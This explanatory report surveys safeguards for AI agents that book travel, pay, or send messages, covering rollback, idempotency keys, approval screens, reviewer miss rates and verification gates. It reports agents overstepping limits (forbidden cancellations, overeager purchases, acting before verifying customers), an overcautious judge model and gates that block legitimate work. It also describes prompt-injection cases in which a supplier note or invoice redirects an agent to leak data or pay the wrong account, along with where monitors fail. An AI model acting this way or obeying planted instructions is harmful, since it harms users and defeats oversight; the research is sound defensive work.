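Cancelling completed steps after a later one fails is an old technique. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described it in 1987 for long database operations and called such a sequence a saga. Each step T_i has a compensating step C_i. If the task fails after step j, the system carries out

T_1, T_2, …, T_j, C_j, …, C_2, C_1

Suppose the agent buys a refundable flight and reserves a hotel, then finds that no airport transfer is available, and the consultant can't make her meeting without one. The agent cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A transfer booked under a flight number, for example, might be harder to cancel once the flight booking is gone.

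*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this pattern to tasks that several language-model agents share. It pairs each operation with a compensating one, and it validates the agents' work separately so no agent has to judge its own output.

A saga needs no outbox, so the agent gets real answers from the airline and the hotel as it works. But each step takes effect before anyone has checked the whole task, and a cancellation can fail or cost money. Atomix reports a failed cancellation to the operator as "unresolved", and someone then has to call the hotel.

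### Refusing steps that have no undo

A stricter design allows only steps that it can reverse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. The system refuses any action that has no matching undo operation. It can sometimes replace such an action with a reversible one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

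STRATUS measures how badly the cloud system is doing before and after each attempted repair. The severity of a state s is

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

where |A| counts the active alerts, |V| the broken service commitments and |L| the unhealthy machines, and the weights w set how much each counts. If severity after the repair is no higher than before, the repair stands. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, STRATUS undoes the steps in reverse order. A repair may contain at most 20 commands.

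Judging the whole repair can also save a good plan that looks bad halfway through. In one example, an agent moves work off a failing machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 while the machine is out of use, then falls to 9. A check after each command would have stopped the repair at 18. In another, the agent installs a faulty software image, severity rises from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the original state.

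Being able to undo failed repairs made a large difference in a small test. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo and retry, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed repair often leaves the system in a worse state, which makes the next attempt harder. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with little from live use.

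The rule suits cloud systems better than travel. Many cloud platforms keep a record of the state they should be in and can return to it, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where a change involves outside systems. On the consultant's trip, the rule would exclude nonrefundable fares. The agent could also draft an email to her client, but she would have to send it herself.

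### A payment retried after a timeout

Releasing an action from an outbox can go wrong even after the task has passed every check. If the airline's reply gets lost and the software repeats the request, the consultant may pay twice.

An idempotency key prevents this. It is a code that identifies one intended purchase, however many times the software requests it:

1. The software creates a key for the flight purchase and stores it.
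2. It sends the key with the payment request.
3. The service charges the card and saves the key with the result.
4. The reply gets lost, so the software sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service recognises the key and returns the original result without charging the card again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action when a reply gets lost, using 12 tasks on simulated services and two small language models. Plain retries produced a duplicate in 53.3% of trials. Adding keys reduced this only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. On one of those three, which renewed a subscription, plain retries charged the customer twice in 60% of trials, while retries with a key never did.

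More capable models also had this problem. With plain retries, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated actions in 65.6% of trials. When Sah and colleagues added key support to all 12 services, Gemini and another commercial model produced no duplicates and recovered in 97% of the trials where they could do the task without a fault. The study used only 12 tasks, so the exact rates could differ considerably on other services, but the results suggest that whether a retry is safe depends mostly on the service.

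In these tests, the software computed the key from the task, the tool and the values in the call. If the consultant wanted two identical train tickets, the service would treat the second purchase as a retry and ignore it. If the agent retried the flight with a slightly different fare, the key would change and the airline could sell her a second ticket. It is safer to create the key once, when the purchase enters the outbox, and attach it to every attempt.

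Keys also don't repair an action that stopped halfway. In four tasks where the fault struck in the middle of a change, neither plain retries nor keys led to any recoveries. Checking the service's state before retrying succeeded in about 26% of trials, and all of those successes were on one task.

### Eight ways for the trip to go wrong

Even when every tool works as designed, a lost reply is only one of the ways a trip can end badly. Trofimov and Novikov list eight such anomalies, each of which has an equivalent on the consultant's trip.

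| Anomaly | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The airline's reply gets lost, the agent buys again, and she has two tickets | An idempotency key that the airline recognises |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed purchase worked and finishes the task, but there is no ticket | A way to ask the airline what happened |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent has a refund issued for a hotel deposit that the hotel may never have taken | A check of the deposit before the refund |
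| Uncompensated residue | She calls off the trip, but the agent has already bought a nonrefundable fare | A hold, or a fare with a refund |
| Premature externalisation | The agent tells the client she is coming before her office approves the trip, and the office says no | An outbox |
| Contaminated speculation | The agent tries two plans at once and books a meeting room in one. In the other, it invites the client to that room, then cancels the first plan | A record of which actions depend on which |
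| Conflicting externalisation | Her agent moves the hotel booking to Tuesday while her assistant's agent moves it to Wednesday, and the later request wins | A rule for the order of changes |
| Phantom compensation | The client rearranges his day after her email, and a correction does not restore his old schedule | Control over when he first sees the message |

The first three anomalies arise because the agent does not know whether an action took effect. In a conventional database system, the parties run a recovery procedure to find out. An airline or hotel that sells through an ordinary web service may offer no such procedure.

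No current system covers the whole list. According to Trofimov and Novikov, *Cordon* aims to prevent residue and some premature actions. Atomix also tracks dependencies between competing plans and prevents some conflicts. Both offer partial protection against duplicates and mistaken refunds, but neither controls how an outsider reacts to a message.

An outbox also can't release several irreversible actions at the same instant. Suppose the consultant's plan passes its check with a nonrefundable flight and a prepaid hotel. The software buys the flight, and the hotel then reports that its last room is gone. The plan was sound when the software checked it, but she now has a ticket and nowhere to stay. To prevent this, both companies would have to guarantee her booking, as a hold does, before either made the sale final. If only the hotel offers holds, the agent should place one before buying the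 ticket.

### Tasks that need an answer before they can continue

The most serious objection is that many tasks depend on how other people respond. An agent that negotiates a hotel rate cannot learn whether the hotel will accept $180 until it sends the offer. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that software cannot hold back every action in such a task, and that the ability to compensate for an action afterwards may be the best guarantee available.

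Sebastian Heyneman's agent needed to write to people to arrange a speaking slot in Davos. A designer could have let it send questions but held back any message that accepted terms. That would probably have stopped the 24,000-franc sponsorship, but the system would still have needed a way to recognise an acceptance written in ordinary prose. Even a question can also reveal how much a person is willing to pay.

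Another solution is to divide the errand into several transactions, each ending where the agent needs an answer. The consultant's agent could complete the flight and hotel as one transaction and start a new one for the email. Each division gives up some protection, because the first check cannot cover an email that the agent has not written yet, though the second check can use the record of the first transaction. A negotiation with ten exchanges would need ten releases, which is close to checking each action separately.

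A good plan can also go out of date while it waits for review. If the consultant reviews the trip three hours after the agent prepares it, the hold on her seat may have lapsed and the fare may have risen. The software then has to check the plan again with the new price, and she may have to review it again. miclchen roughly estimates that a person could review 20 routine actions in two to five minutes on a well-designed screen, but this leaves out the time before the person starts.

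An agent can also be wrong about which of its actions have taken effect. If it treats an email still in the outbox as sent, it may write a second one that refers to the first. Telling the agent that the email is pending, as Atomix does, is more accurate than reporting success, but the agent then has to plan for a reviewer possibly rejecting the email.

### What a cancellation leaves behind

Compensation can return money more easily than it can withdraw information, such as the travel dates in a hotel reservation. If Atomix makes a reservation early, the hotel can see it before the task commits. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limitation so that Atomix can work with ordinary booking services.

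Messages are harder to undo because people read them. miclchen describes an agent that arranges a job interview and puts confidential salary information in the calendar invitation. Someone can cancel the invitation, but the candidate may already have seen the figure. An employer can also technically withdraw a job offer, but it may lose the candidate's trust.

A designer therefore has to consider both whether an action's cost can be refunded and what the action reveals. If the consultant's hotel gives full refunds and she does not mind it knowing her dates, her agent can safely reserve a room before the final check. If she is travelling to discuss a confidential merger, a reservation under her name may reveal too much, and the agent should keep that request in the outbox too.

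## Whether people or automated reviewers catch wrong actions

An outbox can hold back a hotel request that would reveal the consultant's confidential trip, but a person or a program still has to notice the problem before the request is sent. The same is true of a purchase on an approval screen or a tool call awaiting automated review. Designers disagree about whether people or software are better at recognising wrong actions.

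A fair comparison of human and automated reviewers needs both the miss rate, which is the share of wrong actions that a checkpoint lets through, and the false-block rate, which is the share of legitimate actions that it stops. The largest such comparison reports only misses.

### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test comparing people with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews a coding agent's riskier actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

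The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

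Adding a person as a second check on auto mode would have helped very little in this test. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The consultant gets two prompts per trip, so the early figure is closer to her situation, but 17% is still low. Simon Willison, a software blogger, pointed out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

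With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The result is less certain to apply outside the test. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and some may have approved a dangerous command because they had nothing to lose in a test environment. They were also judging computer commands, whereas the consultant would be judging a fare and an email. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode refused in the same sessions.

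The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users had real projects at stake, but they chose their own mode and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work. In tests with outside firms, auto mode also stopped most deliberate attacks.

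### Why people approve 97% of prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than greater trust in the agent. The tester study makes inattention a more likely explanation, because the vendor planted a command that people should have refused.

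The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it begins, so a user can judge it and loses little by asking for another. The contrast suggests that people do object when they understand what they are asked to approve. But agents may also propose unsuitable plans more often than dangerous commands, and rejecting a plan is an easy way to request a small change, so the 39% does not measure how many bad plans people catch.

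The consultant's approval screen should look more like a plan, because she is more likely to notice a problem in "Fly Tuesday, arrive 2:10 p.m., $580, refundable" than in a tool call with the same values.

Many developers have turned off some permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

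Fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. In Yan's simulated day of errands, people who saw only the actions that a model referred to them approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among those who had to approve every action. They were no better at refusing, even though they had fewer decisions to make and most of the actions they saw were overreach.

### A harmless request with a forbidden attachment

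People may also approve a wrong action because the approval prompt leaves out the fact that makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

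The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself gives the user a reason to refuse. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a message to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request.

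Their solution is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four design principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word.
2. **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted recorder instead of the agent's description, and the system checks again if any of them change.
3. **Compose the consequence.** One statement gives the combined effect of the request and the earlier steps. Here it tells the user that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
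4. **Keep every claim checkable.** The user can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen marks any missing evidence.

The screen doesn't label the request a violation. The user still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

The researchers tested the ledger against three other screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. The volunteers reviewed an agent's requests in email and calendar work, cloud documents and purchasing, after workflows of up to 12 steps. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

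| Screen | What it displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Action details | The description and the exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The exact values, the original restriction and every earlier event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
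| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved less than half as many unsafe requests with the ledger as with the conventional prompt. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts, and it is less certain that organising those facts helped. They approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log, a difference of 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger to 3.8 points more, so it includes no difference.

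The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. The false-block rate rose from 8.3% with the conventional prompt to 14.2% with the ledger. Volunteers approved seven of 30 violations that depended on a connection across several steps, both with the ledger and with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files.

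The ledger takes longer to review than a conventional prompt because there is more to read. With two approvals per trip, it would add about half a minute per trip for the consultant. A developer who used it for 100 prompts would spend about 55 minutes on them, compared with 27 minutes for conventional ones. This is another reason to request approval only for binding actions.

The researchers had not registered this exploratory analysis in advance. Their volunteers also had good reason to expect trouble, because every second request was unsafe, which may partly explain why people did so much better here than in Anthropic's test.

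| Test | What people judged | How common wrong actions were | Wrong actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands in a coding session | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | Email, travel and shopping | 7 of 18 prompts | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Office tasks and purchasing | 6 of 12 prompts | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | Office tasks and purchasing | 6 of 12 prompts | 75.8% |

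The tests differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. People caught more of the wrong actions when the actions were familiar and wrong ones were common. The consultant would be familiar with the actions, but wrong ones would be less common because most flights her agent proposes will be acceptable.

### The monitor behind the ledger

The ledger can display a consequence only if software has found it. Its monitor reads the recorded tool calls and their effects, and ignores the agent's account of its work. Like *Cordon*, it tracks where information came from. If L(z) is the set of sources behind a file z, and the agent creates a new file z′ after reading z₁ to z_k, then

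L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

The new file therefore inherits every source the agent read, even if the agent copied only part of the material. Before a consequential action, the monitor works through three verdicts in order:

- **Unknown**, if the record of sources is incomplete.
- **Violation**, if the combined effect breaks the user's restriction.
- **Allowed**, in all other cases.

The monitor caught 107 of 120 scripted violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on 120 matching legitimate actions and returned "unknown" for two. If an "unknown" counts as a miss, it detected 89.2% of the violations, and 95.5% of its alerts were correct. It did better on local violations (95.0%) than on cumulative ones (86.2%). The check added a median of 24 milliseconds and did not use a language model.

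Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, without asking anyone. They tested it with agents built on two small models, each in 120 runs with a planted instruction and 120 without. The gate cut the number of runs in which an unsafe action took effect from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks.

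These results depend on the monitor receiving the user's restriction and a full record of events. Without the restriction, the monitor caught only 37.5% of cumulative violations and raised three times as many false alerts. When some events were missing from the record, it caught 63.8%, and the gate blocked the unknown cases, so only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finished. The tests used 24 pairs of prepared scenarios, so they do not measure how well the monitor would work on an ordinary request such as the consultant's.

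The researchers propose that the gate block clear violations and that a person decide the unknowns, with the missing evidence listed on the screen. They have not tested this arrangement or whether people notice when the ledger's statement is wrong. A confident summary could make a mistaken approval more likely.

### Approvals in 290 reports of file misuse

Controlled tests don't show how approvals fail in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

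Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems.

One user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code that tested whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about that kind of edit. A short, routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" can be just as hard to judge, because the user is approving whatever code the file contains.

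People seem to recognise damage more easily when they can see the result. In 83% of the reports of harm or attacks that record when the affected user noticed, the user noticed immediately. This figure is probably too high, because people who never notice a problem don't report it. Even so, it suggests that some users would have refused the action if the prompt had shown its effect instead of the command.

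Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lists what each command did. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves in eight. The changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's review. This works for files because software can try a change before making it permanent. The consultant's agent can't try out a nonrefundable ticket, but it can show her the fare conditions before buying it.

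A miss rate can't be calculated from these reports, because people don't file reports about bad commands they refused. User review was not the most common problem, as the researchers traced 218 reports to limits in the software around the model and 168 to the model itself, with many reports in more than one group.

### What auto mode misses and blocks by mistake

In its engineering account of auto mode, Anthropic reports that the full system missed about nine (17%) of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. It also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees.

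The 17% is more relevant to the consultant than the 11% from the tester study, because the vendor planted clearly dangerous commands, whereas an overeager action, such as buying a $640 ticket for an important meeting, can look reasonable.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any mistakes that everyone overlooked. The company has also kept revising the classifier, so its current rates may be different.

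What these rates mean in practice depends on how often the agent proposes a wrong action. For N actions, of which a share b is wrong, with a miss rate m and a false-block rate f,

wrong actions allowed = N × b × m

legitimate actions blocked = N × (1 − b) × f

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which ten are wrong and 990 are legitimate. At its measured error rates, auto mode would on average allow 1.7 of the wrong actions (10 × 0.17) and block about four of the legitimate ones (990 × 0.004).

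| Wrong actions per 1,000 | Wrong actions blocked | Wrong actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked | Share of blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 | About one in three |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 4.0 | About five in six |

The reviewer is equally accurate in both rows, but a much larger share of its refusals are mistaken when wrong actions are rare. A user who finds that five in six refusals were mistaken may start overruling them without reading them, just as people approve prompts without reading them.

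A stricter reviewer would make this worse by blocking more legitimate actions. The first stage of auto mode, used alone, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the legitimate ones. In the example with ten wrong actions, it would let through fewer than one of them on average but block 84 legitimate actions.

Small false-block rates also add up over a long session. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions, a session with 100 of them has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. An agent can usually recover by trying another way, but the delay may matter, for example if an airline sells the last seat in the meantime.

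Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The tester study suggests that few people stay that careful through a long coding session. A traveller with two decisions to make might be that careful, but nobody has measured her miss rate on the same actions.

### Language models as judges of customer service

Im's study is closer to the consultant's situation because it concerns airline bookings and retail orders. Agents handled 2,160 simulated conversations with customers, and language models judged whether the agent had acted correctly in each. Two people also labelled a sample of 120 and confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy.

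The smallest judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed 10 or 11 of these 11 cases in every version of the test. Adding the policy document did not help, and neither did removing a limit on how much of the conversation it could read. The next table gives the results without that limit, including how often each judge failed the 55 conversations that both people considered fully correct after discussion.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
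|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also marked 73% of the correct conversations as failures. Such a reviewer, used as a checkpoint, would refuse most of what customers were entitled to. Asking a judge twice would not solve the problem either, because mistakes can be consistent. GPT-4.1 mini repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time.

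A very simple program compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only two correct conversations. But someone has to specify in advance whether the task calls for a change, and for a live request that is often in dispute. The program also doesn't check whether a change is the right one, so it missed 25 cases in which the agent was supposed to change something but got the content or timing wrong. For example, it would pass the consultant's agent if the agent bought a ticket for the wrong day.

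The judges read conversations after they had finished, too late to stop any action. A model that reviews one proposed cancellation before it happens might do better, because it wouldn't be reading a polite conversation with a satisfied customer. There were also only eleven cases, and the weaker judges were older models.

Even people found the policy hard to apply. The two labellers at first agreed on whether the agent had complied in only 65% of the conversations, and in 74% after they settled on a clearer standard. They resolved the remaining disagreements by discussion. An automated reviewer applying the same policy will face the same ambiguities, with less chance to discuss them.

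### A gate that blocked the wrong things

Im also tested gates that check a change before the agent makes it. Without gates, 11.1% of conversations included a forbidden change. The rate was 19.3% for the airline, whose policy gives agents many reasons to refuse, and 0.8% for the retailer. Im then added three controls in turn:

- **Verification** had a model check the evidence before each change but only recorded its objections.
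- **Correction** sent an objection back to the agent for up to two more attempts, then let the last attempt through.
- **Safe termination** blocked a change that still failed and ended the conversation.

Even with all three controls, the number of forbidden changes did not fall significantly. The gates seemed to do harm in one set of retail conversations, where 17 that had gone right without gates went wrong with them, and only four that had gone wrong without gates went right with them. This difference was not statistically significant after Im corrected for the number of comparisons.

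Im traced two of the retail failures to the evidence the verifying model received. The model read a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. If the digest was still too long, the software kept only the last eight messages. In one conversation, the order's status came at character 950 of a lookup result, so the model never received it and rejected a legitimate change five times. In the other, the shortened digest left out the step in which the customer proved their identity.

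Missing evidence is a likely cause of the poor retail results, but Im did not repair the digest and repeat the test. Missing evidence would explain why the gate refused legitimate changes, but not why it let forbidden ones through. The verifier was GPT-4.1 mini, the same model that passed nearly every forbidden change as a judge, so it may have overlooked the same violations when checking changes beforehand.

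### A gate that checks one fact

A much simpler gate worked in a banking test by Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*. The agents had to confirm a customer's identity before changing an account or otherwise altering the bank's records. The researchers tried two ways of enforcing this rule.

They first built software that moved the agent through stages such as greeting, verification and execution. It checked the customer's identity before the execution stage and limited which tools the agent could use at each stage. But the software sometimes misjudged the stage, and the agent could then make a change without the identity check.

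They next removed the stages and attached the rule to the tool calls themselves. Whenever the agent proposed a change, the software checked whether the agent had verified the customer's identity. If not, the software blocked the call before it reached the bank's system and asked the agent to verify the customer.

| Control | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
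|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Check between stages | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Check on each tool call | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the check on each tool call, the agent made none of its 467 changes before verifying the customer. The check guarantees that result, so its effect on task success is more informative. Task success was about the same as without a gate, whereas the staged software cut it by more than half. Having to verify customers first made some tasks take longer, which raised the cost. Lim and colleagues ran this comparison once, on 97 tasks, with a single model that had all the bank documents it needed.

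Written instructions were less reliable. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a change before verification in 41.7% of tasks. Adding detailed instructions reduced this to 15.6%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks correctly.

The banking gate succeeded where Im's gates failed partly because its test was simpler. The software only had to look up a single event, a successful identity check, without interpreting a conversation. Im's verifier had to apply a whole policy to evidence that was sometimes incomplete. The banking gate also blocked every call that failed its test, while Im's verification and correction controls let rejected changes go ahead.

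A gate that checks one fact protects against only one kind of mistake. It would not stop an agent from giving a verified customer a refund that the policy forbids, and the banking agent still failed about half of its tasks with the gate in place. A similar gate could hold the consultant's email until the airline has issued a ticket, but it could not detect whether the email reveals why she is travelling.

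### A trial with people's own money and messages

No participant in these studies had to check payments from their own accounts or messages to their own contacts. Real stakes could make people more careful, but might make little difference after months of correct proposals, when the user is busy and has stopped expecting mistakes.

A trial run by researchers with no product to sell could settle much of this. They would recruit people who already use agents to shop, book travel and write to others, and randomly assign each participant to approve binding actions personally, rely on an automated reviewer, or use both. The trial would have to last long enough for approvals to become routine.

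Researchers would have to wait a long time for enough natural mistakes to study. If 1% of binding actions are wrong and each trip involves two binding actions, a traveller would encounter one wrong action in about 50 trips. To distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 30% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 290 wrong actions in each group, which would take 29,000 binding actions per group at the 1% rate. Researchers would therefore have to plant some mistakes, such as a flight on the wrong date, and stop them from taking effect even if the participant or reviewer approved them.

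Studies should report results for payments and messages separately. A person may catch a wrong price at a glance but be unable to tell whether the arrival time stated in an email is correct. An automated reviewer that can look up the ticket might catch the false time but miss a remark that would offend the client.

Simulated customers can't adequately replace real ones. When Lim and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the share of tasks in which one agent acted before verification fell from 32.0% to 10.4%. Automated scoring is also risky, since the main judge in Im's study passed 92.3% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's own test. Studies should instead ask participants to review their receipts, sent messages and refused requests, and say which actions they had wanted.

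## What must be verified before a payment, a booking or a notification

The information that a reviewer receives, whether the reviewer is a person or a program, partly determines how many wrong actions the reviewer catches. Designers disagree about how much information a check needs. A minimal check examines only the proposed action and the user's authority for it. A full check also examines the evidence the agent collected and the steps that led to the proposal.

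An agent can have the authority to act and still get the details of the action wrong. Even if all five kinds of evidence in Santos-Grueiro's justification are valid, the consultant's email may be going to the wrong Alex, or it may describe a ticket that the agent never looked up. In a payment, a thief may have supplied the bank account details.

### The right tool and the wrong Alex

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studies agents that choose the correct tool but use it on the wrong person or object. An agent asked to "email Alex about the launch" may write to the wrong Alex, attach the wrong document or reply in the wrong thread. The email tool accepts all of these calls, so checking only that a call is well formed will not catch the errors.

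Their solution is a gate between the agent's choice of tool and the call itself. Each tool has a list of the things the agent must identify before using it. An email tool always needs a recipient and sometimes needs a thread or an attachment. For each name or description in the request, the gate collects every plausible match and scores it from 0 to 1. The call goes through only if

s(m, ê, S) > τ and s(m, ê, S) − s(m, e₂, S) > δ

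where m is the user's wording, S is the current state of her contacts, files and other records, ê is the best match and e₂ is the runner-up. The threshold τ excludes weak matches, and the margin δ excludes near ties.

Suppose τ is 0.7, δ is 0.2, and the consultant has two clients called Alex, who score 0.85 and 0.80. The best score is above τ, but the gap of 0.05 is smaller than δ, so the agent has to ask her which Alex she means. The question should include a detail that distinguishes them, such as where each one works.

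Babu and Indukuri tested several methods on 60 office tasks with five models, which gave 300 runs per method.

| Method | Correct actions | Actions on the wrong target | Stopped to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| No gate, but the agent receives a list of matches | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gate with a threshold and a margin | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate that also requires recorded evidence for each match | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

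No agent chose the wrong tool in any run. Adding a list of matches made no difference, because the agent still had to pick one without asking.

The gates prevented every wrong action but also interrupted many correct ones. The simpler gate reduced correct actions by 42 percentage points, so it interrupted at least 1.6 correct actions for each wrong one it prevented. Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the request had a single plausible match. They also did not let the ungated agents ask questions, which probably made those agents look worse. The gate's scores came from prompts instead of a calibrated model, and better scores might reduce the interruptions. None of the tasks involved a payment.

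The mistakes clustered in a few kinds of task. Without a gate, agents chose the wrong calendar event in every task that depended on time, and the wrong person or object in 20% of runs where names collided. They never confused document versions or customer accounts. There were only a few tasks of each kind, but the pattern suggests that designers should start with checks on dates and names.

### Refunding the right charge

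An agent can also identify the right object but act on it without looking up the facts. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who has two charges, C1 and C2, and wants a refund for the duplicate. Before refunding C2, the agent must establish that it is a duplicate, that it is still eligible for a refund and what its amount is.

If the agent looks up C1, finds $49.99 and refunds $49.99 on C2, the amount may be correct by luck. The refund then produces a reference number, R42, and a message to the customer must use that number instead of one from another refund. The rule is

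Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a

where R(a) is the list of facts that action a requires. Evidence counts only if it concerns the same charge, person or document as the action, in its current state.

Lin and colleagues built 656 test cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. They ran five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two software harnesses. A ledger recorded each fact the agent had established, with its source, and an ordinary program compared the ledger with the agent's actions.

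The models judged a given action correctly in 77.9% to 97.7% of cases, but succeeded in 31.3% to 61.1% when they had to look up the facts and carry out one action themselves. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where an agent tried to act, it did so before establishing all the required facts. When agents had established the facts first, they acted correctly in at least 93% of attempts for nine of the ten combinations.

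The researchers also made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and reran three of the combinations. The agents still acted about half the time. Warning them that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe had no reliable effect. Oddly, the agents acted less often when the requester claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, perhaps because the claim drew attention to its absence.

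These percentages do not measure harm, because an unsupported action can still be the right one, and the researchers decided which facts each action required. The records were also fictional. Even so, the results support putting the ledger in the checkpoint. The checkpoint could block the refund until the agent has looked up C2, which the agent could often do in seconds before trying again. For the consultant's email, the checkpoint would require the agent to have read the issued ticket for this trip.

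### Which values an invoice may supply

A value can refer to the right object but come from someone who should not be able to set it. *PROVISO* describes a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C instead. The agent has to take the amount from the invoice but must not take the recipient from it.

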